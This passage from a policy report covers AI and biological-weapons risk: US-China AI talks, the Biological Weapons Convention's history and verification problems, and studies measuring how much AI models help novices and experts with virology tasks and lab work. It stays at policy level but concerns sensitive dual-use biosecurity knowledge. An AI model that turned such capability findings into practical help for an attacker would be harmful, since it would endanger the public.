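Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The quoted passages do not mention biology. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the presidents also agreed to improve crisis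 communication between their armed forces but reached no major breakthrough.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

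On 10 November, before the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before their release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In September, however, Trump had said that new guardrails might cause the United States to lose its lead.

The May and September meetings therefore produced a forum and a hotline for AI, but no announced commitment on biology. Officials could still use the forum to discuss including biological tests among those done before a model's release, and the theft of a powerful biological model would be an obvious reason to use the hotline. But someone would have to put these subjects on the agenda, and finance officials may not think to do so.

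### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants agreement among a larger group of countries. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

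The G20 is a sensible place to try this. It includes the United States, China, Russia and India, and the European Union and African Union represent many smaller countries. But it works by consensus, has no permanent staff, and its leaders' declarations are not binding. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain may therefore have to ask other governments for promises it has not yet written into its own law.

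The compact is about AI in general. Its provisions on incidents and independent checks could apply to models that help people make biological weapons, but only if the negotiators write them that way. They have a precedent in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, named biotechnology as an area of particular concern. That declaration led to further summits and helped establish government testing institutes, but it did not lead to binding rules.

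### What followed Nixon's decision

Supporters of starting with a few major powers can point to the history of the BWC. In July 1969 Britain submitted a draft treaty on biological weapons alone, but the Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time. On 25 November President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 Nixon extended the decision to toxins.

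Nixon's advisers had concluded that biological weapons were unreliable and added little to the American nuclear arsenal. They also saw that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help poorer countries, so the United States would gain if every country gave it up.

The Soviet Union dropped its objection in March 1971. That August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts in Geneva, and the treaty opened for signature in April 1972. It took effect in March 1975, less than five and a half years after Nixon's announcement. Two other governments had helped turn one government's decision into a treaty, and so into a general rule.

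Agreeing quickly on the Biological Weapons Convention had drawbacks. Britain's draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use, but the final text sends complaints to the Security Council, where the great powers have vetoes. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme after signing. China and France did not join until 1984, when China complained that the treaty lacked effective verification.

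Nixon also gave up something the American armed forces could do without. No leading power thinks of advanced AI that way, so his decision is a better precedent for a narrow promise than for a general limit on AI. For example, the United States or China could forbid its own developers to publish the weights of the riskiest biological tools, and invite others to do the same. Trump's pledge at the UN in 2025 to use AI to verify the BWC was also unilateral, though so far it is only a promise. A government that acts alone loses little if nobody follows, and it doesn't need to wait for negotiations in Geneva.

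### Countries outside the room

A deal between two governments does not directly bind a terrorist or a company. Universities, start-ups and contract laboratories now have much of the relevant capability, as the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* observes. The United States and China could pass laws to bind their own companies, as BWC members are already expected to do. But RAND's survey found leading biological tools in 24 countries, and a DNA supplier in a third country could ignore the deal.

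Even an incomplete deal would be useful if it covered the most capable models, because developers elsewhere would need time to catch up. It would also give the United States and China a reason to jointly press other suppliers, which neither can do very effectively while accusing the other of unfair trade.

Governments left out of the talks may refuse to follow the agreement. India rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as favouring the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, and it later built its own. The World Internet Conference report likewise argues that all countries should have a voice in the rules for AI because the risks cross borders. It notes that the UN General Assembly has decided to set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it.

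China may not want to look as if it is running the world with the United States, either. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Those partners would probably expect China to argue for wider access to the technology, which is not what Washington wants from the talks.

The best way to answer countries left out of the drafting is to let a few governments write the first draft and then let every country join on the same terms. The Biological Weapons Convention grew this way, and unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it gave no permanent privilege to the countries that drafted it. A rule that let American and Chinese scientists use a tool but denied it to Indian scientists would repeat the nuclear treaty's mistake.

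### Can rivals agree on anything useful?

Mutual suspicion may prevent a deal of any size. Jiang Tianjiao, a professor at Fudan University who supports the talks, said in News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026) that many Chinese security scholars see American safety proposals as a trap. They point out that Trump was loosening AI rules at home while his officials talked to China about risk. Many Americans believe that China is secretly racing towards superintelligence, which Chinese scholars deny.

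The major powers also want different things on biological weapons. China favours returning to the protocol that negotiators worked on in the 1990s, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, while Russia wants agreed lists of pathogens and equipment. The United States rejected that protocol in 2001. Limiting the talks to a few major powers would not settle this disagreement, and the inspections that Russia, Britain and the United States tried with one another in the 1990s also broke down.

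Xiao replies that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. The Cold War hotline is a fair example. Washington and Moscow set it up in 1963, while still aiming missiles at each other, because both feared starting a war by mistake. A warning channel requires less trust than a ban on weapons, since each government can check what it hears against its own intelligence. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University is more doubtful about broader cooperation. She told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI in their competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

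Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies divided bureaucracies and the turnover of senior American officials with each new administration as obstacles alongside distrust. It warns that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can test models, define thresholds and act on the results. For biology, virologists and public health officials would need to join talks that finance ministries now lead. The presidents could arrange this without a treaty and before deciding whether they trust each other.

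## How much AI adds to the biological threat, and for whom

Most of the proposals above assume that AI makes a biological attack easier, but they concern different attackers. A student working alone, a team of trained biologists, an employee of a high-containment laboratory and a state weapons programme each lack different things, so the same model may help one a great deal and another hardly at all. Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much better a person performs a task with AI than with other available help, usually an internet search. They have measured it several times for novices and less often for trained people. Claims about uplift for insiders and governments rest almost entirely on argument rather than measurement.

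### Novices at a computer

The worry about novices dates from 2023, when a classroom exercise at MIT showed that chatbots would discuss candidate pandemic pathogens and how people might acquire them. Two controlled studies the next year were more reassuring, as Chan and colleagues report. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit over the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without AI.

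Models then improved quickly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology on problems from eight sets of difficult tests. Participants worked entirely on computers and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some could use several leading models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet.

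Participants with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly, a slightly larger increase than in the scores. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, so the AI users still got most answers wrong.

However, the problems were hard for everyone. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus laboratories, novices with AI scored 27.7 per cent, novices without AI 5.1 per cent, and experts 22.2 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI.

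AI gave no advantage on one long virology task. Every participant had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for it, although a mistake in the instructions also affected the task. On many of the tests, the models did better alone than with a novice operating them. Safeguards made little difference, since 89.6 per cent of the AI users gave no sign of having trouble with them.

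### Novices in a laboratory

Answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest randomised trial so far of how AI affects novices' laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The participants worked in a real laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

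The participants' five tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no biology teaching. The AI models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant.

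AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong's team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But the models often made mistakes when a task required exact genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. By the end, the AI group thought AI was less useful than they had in the second week, while the group without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

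Only nine people finished the core tasks, far fewer than specialists and experienced forecasters had expected when they predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect from those models is unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

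Some critics think assessments of this kind understate the danger. Chan and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Brent and McKelvey, who argue that people exaggerate the importance of *tacit knowledge*, the skills scientists learn by practice and can't easily write down. They found that leading models could accurately guide a user through recreating a known human virus. Their analysis came out before the trial's results, and somebody still has to carry out the instructions. But the trial lends the critics some support. Specialists had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the novices without AI managed it.

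One of the trial's organisers gives other reasons for caution in an article for the evaluation group METR (2026). Participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Outside developers can also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The models in the trial are also now well over a year old, which is a long time in this field.

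In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also practised tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. Nobody yet knows whether these advantages outweigh the reasons for thinking that the trial understates the risk.

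Even a much larger effect would not increase the risk of an outbreak proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

### Trained people and small groups

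People with a biology degree may gain more from the same model than novices, because they can ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. Experts in the relevant field probably gain mostly speed, while experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

In the original Virology Capabilities Test, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 per cent. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1 per cent, and o3 did better than 94 per cent of them. Later models have scored higher. In the summer of 2025, xAI reported about 60 per cent for Grok 4.

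These results matter because many amateur projects fail at troubleshooting. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. It later killed people with a nerve agent. A patient adviser with a virologist's knowledge might have told the cult what it was doing wrong, but a written test can't show that the advice would have been good enough or that the cult would have followed it.

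Newer tests measure whether models can complete a whole piece of work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. OpenAI's o4-mini-high also wrote instructions that a robot in a real laboratory used to assemble DNA correctly. Another system, CRISPR-GPT, helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Robots could eventually replace some of the manual skill that novices lack, but for now the robot has to belong to someone with a working laboratory.

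In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a dangerous planning task with the model's help, compared with 0.37 with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable.

No trial like the Massachusetts one has tested people who already have laboratory experience. METR explains that expert teams are harder to recruit than students, that success is harder to define when the research is new, and that such work needs closer supervision. These difficulties are real, but they leave the largest gap in the evidence where AI might matter most, because a few trained people who pool their skills can turn better advice into practical results, which a novice often can't do.

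### Insiders and states

An insider may need very little help from AI. The scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters worked at the US Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases, and had the training, the equipment and the bacteria. AI might help such an insider with a task outside their speciality. The greater difficulty, as Chan and colleagues note, is that insiders can get around verification and monitoring, which makes a model's built-in safeguards less effective.

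No public experiment has measured what AI adds to a state programme, and it is hard to imagine one. Chan's team expects governments to gain less in relative terms because they already have so much capability. There is a sensible but untested argument that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms if it goes to an organisation with specialist staff, secret data and automated laboratories.

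Anthropic is also worried about states. It cites the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which finds that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The further claim that access to frontier AI could accelerate these programmes is Anthropic's own. A state might use AI to shorten years of trial and error, but that would not make the weapons easier to control, which is the difficulty Lewis emphasises. Access rules would do little to stop a government, which can train its own model, adapt one whose weights are public or try to steal a better one.

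### Viruses designed by AI

Much of the evidence so far concerns known biological agents. Some scientists worry more that AI could help design a new pathogen, for which no test or vaccine would be ready.

The nearest thing to a demonstration involves *bacteriophages*, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Researchers used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes based on a small, well-studied phage called ΦX174. In laboratory tests, 16 of the designs produced viable phages, several of them quite different in sequence from any known virus. The new viruses that prompted Lewis's August 2026 article also infect bacteria. Doctors hope to use such phages against infections that resist antibiotics.

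This was an advance because the models designed whole working viruses, not just single proteins. Designing a human pathogen would be much harder. ΦX174 has only about 5,400 letters of genetic code, and scientists have studied it for decades. They can grow phages quickly in bacteria and discard the many designs that fail. A virus dangerous to people would have to reproduce in human cells, spread from person to person and overcome the immune system, and nobody can reliably predict those properties from a genetic sequence. A later analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found that Evo 2's viable phages stayed within a narrow evolutionary range of known ones.

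According to Chan's team, no published study has yet shown a new human pathogen designed by AI and confirmed to work in a laboratory. They distinguish several achievements that news reports tend to conflate: predicting a protein's structure, designing a gene, designing a viable organism, and designing an organism with harmful properties. The phages were viable, but they are a very simple kind of virus.

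Governments still have some reason for concern, because improving an existing virus may be easier than inventing one. Scientists already combine AI with repeated experiments to adjust properties of proteins, including viral proteins, mainly to make better vaccines. Somebody with a good laboratory could try to use the same cycle of design and testing to cause harm, although each round would take time, skill and materials.

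### The developers' thresholds

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model long before academics have finished studying it. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, covers help with making known weapons. The higher, CB-2, covers help with making new ones, and the company's test is roughly whether a model could replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

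Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, CB-2, and it has become less sure that they fall short of CB-2. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic called its decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion on both thresholds, again with some uncertainty. In November, the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either.

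*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise behind the November decision. The 32 participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages or rare earths, and 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how original an idea was or which technical details mattered.

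OpenAI made a similar decision about known threats in July 2025. It had no definitive evidence that its ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it applied the safeguards meant for a model that could.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's November decision but wants the company to say what result would have triggered the threshold. Mowshowitz expects the models to improve suddenly once someone overcomes their present weaknesses, and is not convinced that these tests would reveal the improvement in advance. MCNAIR's outside review of the September decision makes the related criticism that Anthropic's judgement depends mostly on the models' poor strategic thinking and badly calibrated advice in exercises with human participants. The newest automated test for the higher threshold that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

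These criticisms are fair. Exercises with people are slow and expensive, so a company can run only a few. The failures that now keep a model below the threshold are also ones its developers are trying to fix for ordinary scientific customers.

The choice of comparison can also hide a gradual increase in the help AI provides. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. The trial compared Reflection's new model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, and not with an internet search. This is a reasonable way to find out what one more release would add, but if every developer compares its model with the last one, each increase may look small while the total help available keeps growing. Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that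 nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

Companies also often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the Massachusetts trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and more than a year of work by four people. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes a separate series of large trials, perhaps twice a year, to check whether the quicker tests are reliable. If a trial found a serious problem, a company could still strengthen the safeguards on a model it hosts, but not on one whose weights it had published.

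Some safeguards are now much stricter than those in the Zhang study. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it first launched Fable 5, and later worked to let more of the legitimate ones through. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos under a managed access scheme whose terms Anthropic sets.

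### Matching the institution to the attacker

Each kind of attacker is vulnerable to different measures, and different institutions control them.

| Attacker | What AI may add | Most useful measures | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Knowledge and a better plan | DNA screening, safeguards on hosted models | Suppliers and AI companies, under national law |
| Trained person or small group | Troubleshooting, skills from other fields | The same, with stricter customer checks and laboratory licensing | National agencies, with common standards abroad |
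| Insider | Help outside their own speciality | Staff vetting, inventories, a second person's approval | Laboratories and their inspectors |
| State | Speed | Treaties, intelligence, deterrence | Global bodies, alliances and major powers |
| Anyone with a new agent | A design that no list contains | Broad sequencing, fast vaccines, good hospitals | Health agencies at every level |

The evidence best supports stronger controls on suppliers, laboratories and hosted models. AI has helped people much more with planning than with physical work, and an attacker with an excellent plan still needs DNA, equipment and somewhere to use them. These controls would be worth having even if AI added nothing, because five people in the Massachusetts trial completed the core tasks with only the internet once they were given a laboratory and the right materials.

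That reasoning is weaker for a group that already has its own laboratory, and it could become weaker for everyone. Chan's team warns that the physical barrier may fall as automated laboratories improve. A customer might then send a design to a remote automated laboratory without ever learning to do the work by hand. The company that owned the laboratory would become another supplier, and would need to check its customers and have a person approve dangerous work.

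The uplift studies provide much less evidence about states. Students' difficulties with cell culture don't show what a military institute could do, and the case for treaties and deterrence rests on secret programmes that existed long before AI. If AI does speed up such programmes, other governments will have less time to notice them, which is a reason to improve intelligence and to settle disputes over the BWC sooner. But these experiments give someone who thinks the treaty is unworkable little reason to change their mind.

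The phage experiments show that a list of known pathogens will become a poorer guide to what people can make, though they do not prove that governments must prepare for an AI-designed plague. Detection and treatment that do not depend on such lists would also help in natural outbreaks, so a government could pay for broad sequencing and faster vaccines without first deciding how dangerous Evo 2 is.

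Better evidence on how much AI helps trained people would be most useful in choosing between these measures. If AI made experienced biologists only slightly faster, supplier controls and ordinary laboratory security might be enough for some years. If it let a small team do what once needed a national institute, the distinction between private and state threats would largely disappear, and national screening laws would need support from intelligence services and alliances. The Massachusetts trial cost $1.9 million, nearly as much as the BWC's budget for 2023, so the treaty's staff could not afford such studies. METR suggests that AI companies could pool the money or that government AI institutes could do the work. The institutes seem the better choice, since the companies have a stake in the results.

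## Can a ban on biological weapons be verified, and would AI help?

*Verification* means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its treaty obligations, such as not secretly making biological weapons. Feakes (2023), in *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, recalls that governments understood from the beginning that the treaty would rest on national rather than international means of verification. In practice this means satellites and spies, and since few countries have many of either, the rest have to trust those that do.

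### Why inspectors can't simply count

A ban on chemical weapons is easier to verify than one on biological weapons, though still not easy, because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent and the factories and ingredients are fairly distinctive. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, governments declared their stocks and plants, and inspectors counted the munitions and watched their destruction. In 2023 inspectors confirmed that the last of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared agent had been destroyed. They can still miss what a government doesn't declare. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes in 2013, and inspectors spent the next decade finding gaps in its account.

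A biological programme leaves inspectors much less to count. Microbes reproduce, so in peacetime a state can keep a small collection of cultures and the means to grow more instead of a large stockpile. Staff can sterilise a fermenter before inspectors arrive. The equipment is also dual use. Fluegel (2025) notes in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the same machines and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, and that an observer can't immediately tell which. For this reason, some specialists increasingly believe that true verification may be impossible.

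Even a complete inventory wouldn't show whether a country was complying with the BWC, because the treaty's general purpose criterion makes legality depend on what the holder intends. A laboratory that studies how a bacterium resists antibiotics may be looking for a better treatment or a better weapon, and its notebooks could look much the same either way. Inspectors therefore look for things that don't fit the stated purpose, such as a vaccine plant with far more capacity than its market needs, or heavy military security around an animal feed factory. Such signs justify suspicion but don't prove a violation, since companies sometimes build plants that are too big and armies do legitimate defensive work.

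### What visitors to Soviet laboratories saw

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and soon afterwards created Biopreparat, which made ordinary medicines and hid much of a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. Western satellites photographed many of the buildings, but the pictures could not show what was in the fermenters, and analysts disagreed about what they were looking at.

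The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979 were the best clue to the Soviet weapons program. American officials suspected an accident at the military plant there, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In the 1980s, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson talked to Soviet doctors and found the meat explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, his team interviewed families in the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had spent the day of the release in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Meselson reached the opposite conclusion once he could investigate freely in the city instead of relying on selected testimony.

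Western governments learned the scale of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States then pressed Moscow for access, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites. At one they saw a test chamber with dented walls, which suggested experiments with explosives. At another, a scientist let slip that the institute was working with smallpox. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, but their hosts denied it and nobody had found a weapon.

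A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. One member, Ken Alibek, was a senior Biopreparat official who had believed that the United States still had a weapons programme. The visits convinced him that it did not, and he defected the following year. The team's official report on the same visits concluded that the programme still existed.

In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme, and in September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their non-military biological sites to one another, with military sites to follow. During visits in 1993 and 1994, Western experts saw more signs of past weapons work, while Russian visitors voiced suspicions about American sites, including one owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three governments then failed to agree on access to military laboratories, and the process ended. Russia has never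 opened its main military biological institutes to foreign inspectors.

These visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. Without his testimony, they would probably not have uncovered the programme, because the visitors would not have known where to go or what to ask. The visits also could not establish that the programme had ended, which was what Western governments most wanted to know.

### Iraq's missing growth medium

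United Nations inspectors in Iraq had much greater powers. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological weapons and to let inspectors go wherever they liked. Iraq said it had no such weapons. In the first months, inspectors visited Al Hakam, a remote plant that had been Iraq's main factory for anthrax and botulinum toxin. Iraq described it as an animal feed factory, and the inspectors were suspicious but could not prove anything.

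Trade records eventually exposed Iraq's lie. Inspectors learned from foreign suppliers that in 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria. Its hospitals needed far less than one tonne a year. Iraq could not explain the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted having made biological agents. It admitted loading them into bombs and missile warheads only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected in August. The inspectors had Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

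The most intrusive biological inspections ever attempted took four years to expose Iraq's programme, even though Iraq had been defeated in war and was under sanctions. They succeeded because the inspectors stayed, compared documents from several countries and kept asking about the same discrepancy. A team that visited Al Hakam for only two days could have reported only an animal feed factory with an unusual layout.

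The inspectors then could not confirm that Iraq's weapons were gone. Iraq said it had destroyed them in 1991, but it had kept poor records, so nobody could account for all the growth medium. Many foreign officials believed the gap meant Iraq had a hidden stockpile. American intelligence agencies also believed an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile weapons laboratories. A new inspection team returned in November 2002 and found no sign of an active programme, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in the early 1990s.

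Sceptics of verification usually cite the four years that inspectors lost at Al Hakam in Iraq. By early 2003, however, inspectors were closer to the truth about Iraq's weapons than the world's best-funded intelligence services. But no number of visits could prove that Iraq had nothing left, so governments that wanted to believe the worst could still do so.

### Twenty-one measures and a 210-page protocol

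While these visits were going on, BWC members were trying to design a verification system that would cover all of them. In 1991 they set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine verification "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, studying satellite images and collecting trade data. Others required people on site to interview staff, audit records, take samples, give medical examinations or monitor equipment continuously.

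For each measure, the experts asked how much it would reveal, whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work, what it would cost and how it would affect research and trade secrets. They found that no measure could show on its own whether a member was complying. Sampling, for instance, can identify an organism but not the reason for growing it. An audit can show that growth medium is missing, and an interview may then produce an explanation that another record contradicts. The experts concluded that some measures would strengthen the treaty and, to varying degrees, increase confidence that members were obeying it.

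This modest endorsement was enough to start negotiations. According to a paper of the 1994 BWC Special Conference, there was general support for a legally binding instrument and for keeping all 21 measures under consideration. Members created an Ad Hoc Group, which held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. A report of the BWC Ad Hoc Group lists separate coordinators for definitions, compliance measures, investigations and confidentiality, among other subjects. In March 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a 210-page draft protocol intended to settle the remaining disputes.

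The draft had three main parts:

- **Declarations.** Governments would have had to report their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other facilities every year.
- **Visits.** A new international organisation would have sent small teams to declared facilities, some chosen at random, to check that the declarations were accurate.
- **Investigations.** A member that suspected a breach could have asked for an investigation of a particular facility or of an unusual outbreak.

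The United States rejected the draft and its whole approach in July 2001. American officials argued that the protocol would not improve compliance and would endanger national security and commercial secrets. Visitors to a biodefence laboratory might learn which diseases the country was unprepared for, and visitors to a drug company might learn how it made a valuable product. The other negotiators saw no point in a protocol without the country that had the largest biotechnology industry, and the talks collapsed. Many specialists, including Meselson, criticised the decision.

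The American argument about detection was strong. Random visits to declared facilities would not have found an undeclared one, and a government with a secret programme could have kept that work out of its declared laboratories. The protocol's supporters wanted only to make it harder to hide a weapons programme inside a legitimate institute, as Biopreparat had done. A government would have had to invent a consistent story for each site and repeat it to different visitors for years. Trained inspectors with agreed procedures would also have been in place when someone like Pasechnik defected.

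### What AI might add

AI could carry out some of the remote measures on the VEREX list far faster than people can. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a study from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes tools that might search scientific publications, satellite images and government declarations for patterns that deserve a closer look. For example, a tool might detect that a group of virologists had stopped publishing shortly before their institute put up a new building with unusual ventilation. An analyst could find the same pattern at one institute, but couldn't read the output of thousands of institutes in dozens of languages.

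The easiest place to start using AI is with the declarations that members submit each year. These arrive as scanned pages, electronic templates and free text, which makes them hard to compare. A language model could extract the names of laboratories, their activities and the laws that govern them, and then flag any facility that was listed the previous year but is now missing. Smith and colleagues suggest that governments use such a tool to catch mistakes in their own drafts before submitting them. Between 2020 and mid-2025, 60 of the 189 members filed every year, 76 filed in some years and 53 did not file at all. Most of the shortfall comes from a lack of staff and continuity rather than from political resistance, so drafting software might well lead more governments to file.

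Trade data may be more revealing, as Iraq's imports of growth medium were. An AI tool could compare exporters' records with importers' records and with the size of a country's drug industry. Export officials are already discussing using AI to classify products and check buyers. But governments and companies treat much of the trade data as confidential, and no international body has the right to collect it. A country that makes its own fermenters and growth medium would also leave few traces in foreign trade records.

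Genetic sequences are another possible source of evidence. Revill (2024) points out in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* that negotiators in the 1990s did not have today's open-source methods or *microbial forensics*, the study of genetic and other traces that may show where a microbe came from. AI could help find signs of engineering in a sample. It would probably be less useful for searching public databases, because a weapons laboratory is unlikely to upload its results.

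AI might also help inspectors on site. Drug manufacturers use it to spot irregularities in their production records, and laboratory inspectors could use it to compare door logs, inventories and equipment records. They could then ask why a fermenter had run all weekend when no one had recorded an experiment. This would have to begin in national inspection systems, since the BWC has no inspectors.

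As of March 2026, Smith and colleagues knew of no AI tool in use for reporting under the BWC or Resolution 1540. The closest comparison they mention is nuclear inspectors' experiments with machine learning, some on surveillance video. But nuclear inspectors already have legal access, cameras in agreed places and a clear idea of what the footage should show. Nobody has agreed on any of these for biology.

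### An AI system "that everyone can trust"

On 23 September 2025, President Trump promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The promise surprised diplomats because American governments had resisted binding verification since 2001. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* records that biological weapons took up less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech and that the White House published no plan.

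Reactions were fairly friendly despite the proposal's lack of detail. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel, and NTI welcomed a head of state's attention to the subject. Fluegel found both strong scepticism and enthusiasm among specialists about AI's usefulness, but nobody who thought it could fill the gap in the treaty by itself. Fluegel advised diplomats to worry less about the technology and use the political opening. For instance, the United States might offer American AI tools to poorer members for medical research and treaty reporting, which would fit the president's aim of exporting them.

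At the UN that autumn, American diplomats encouraged other countries to join the initiative, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. In December they held a lunchtime event in Geneva for BWC members. The annual meeting sat only that day because Russia had blocked the agenda.

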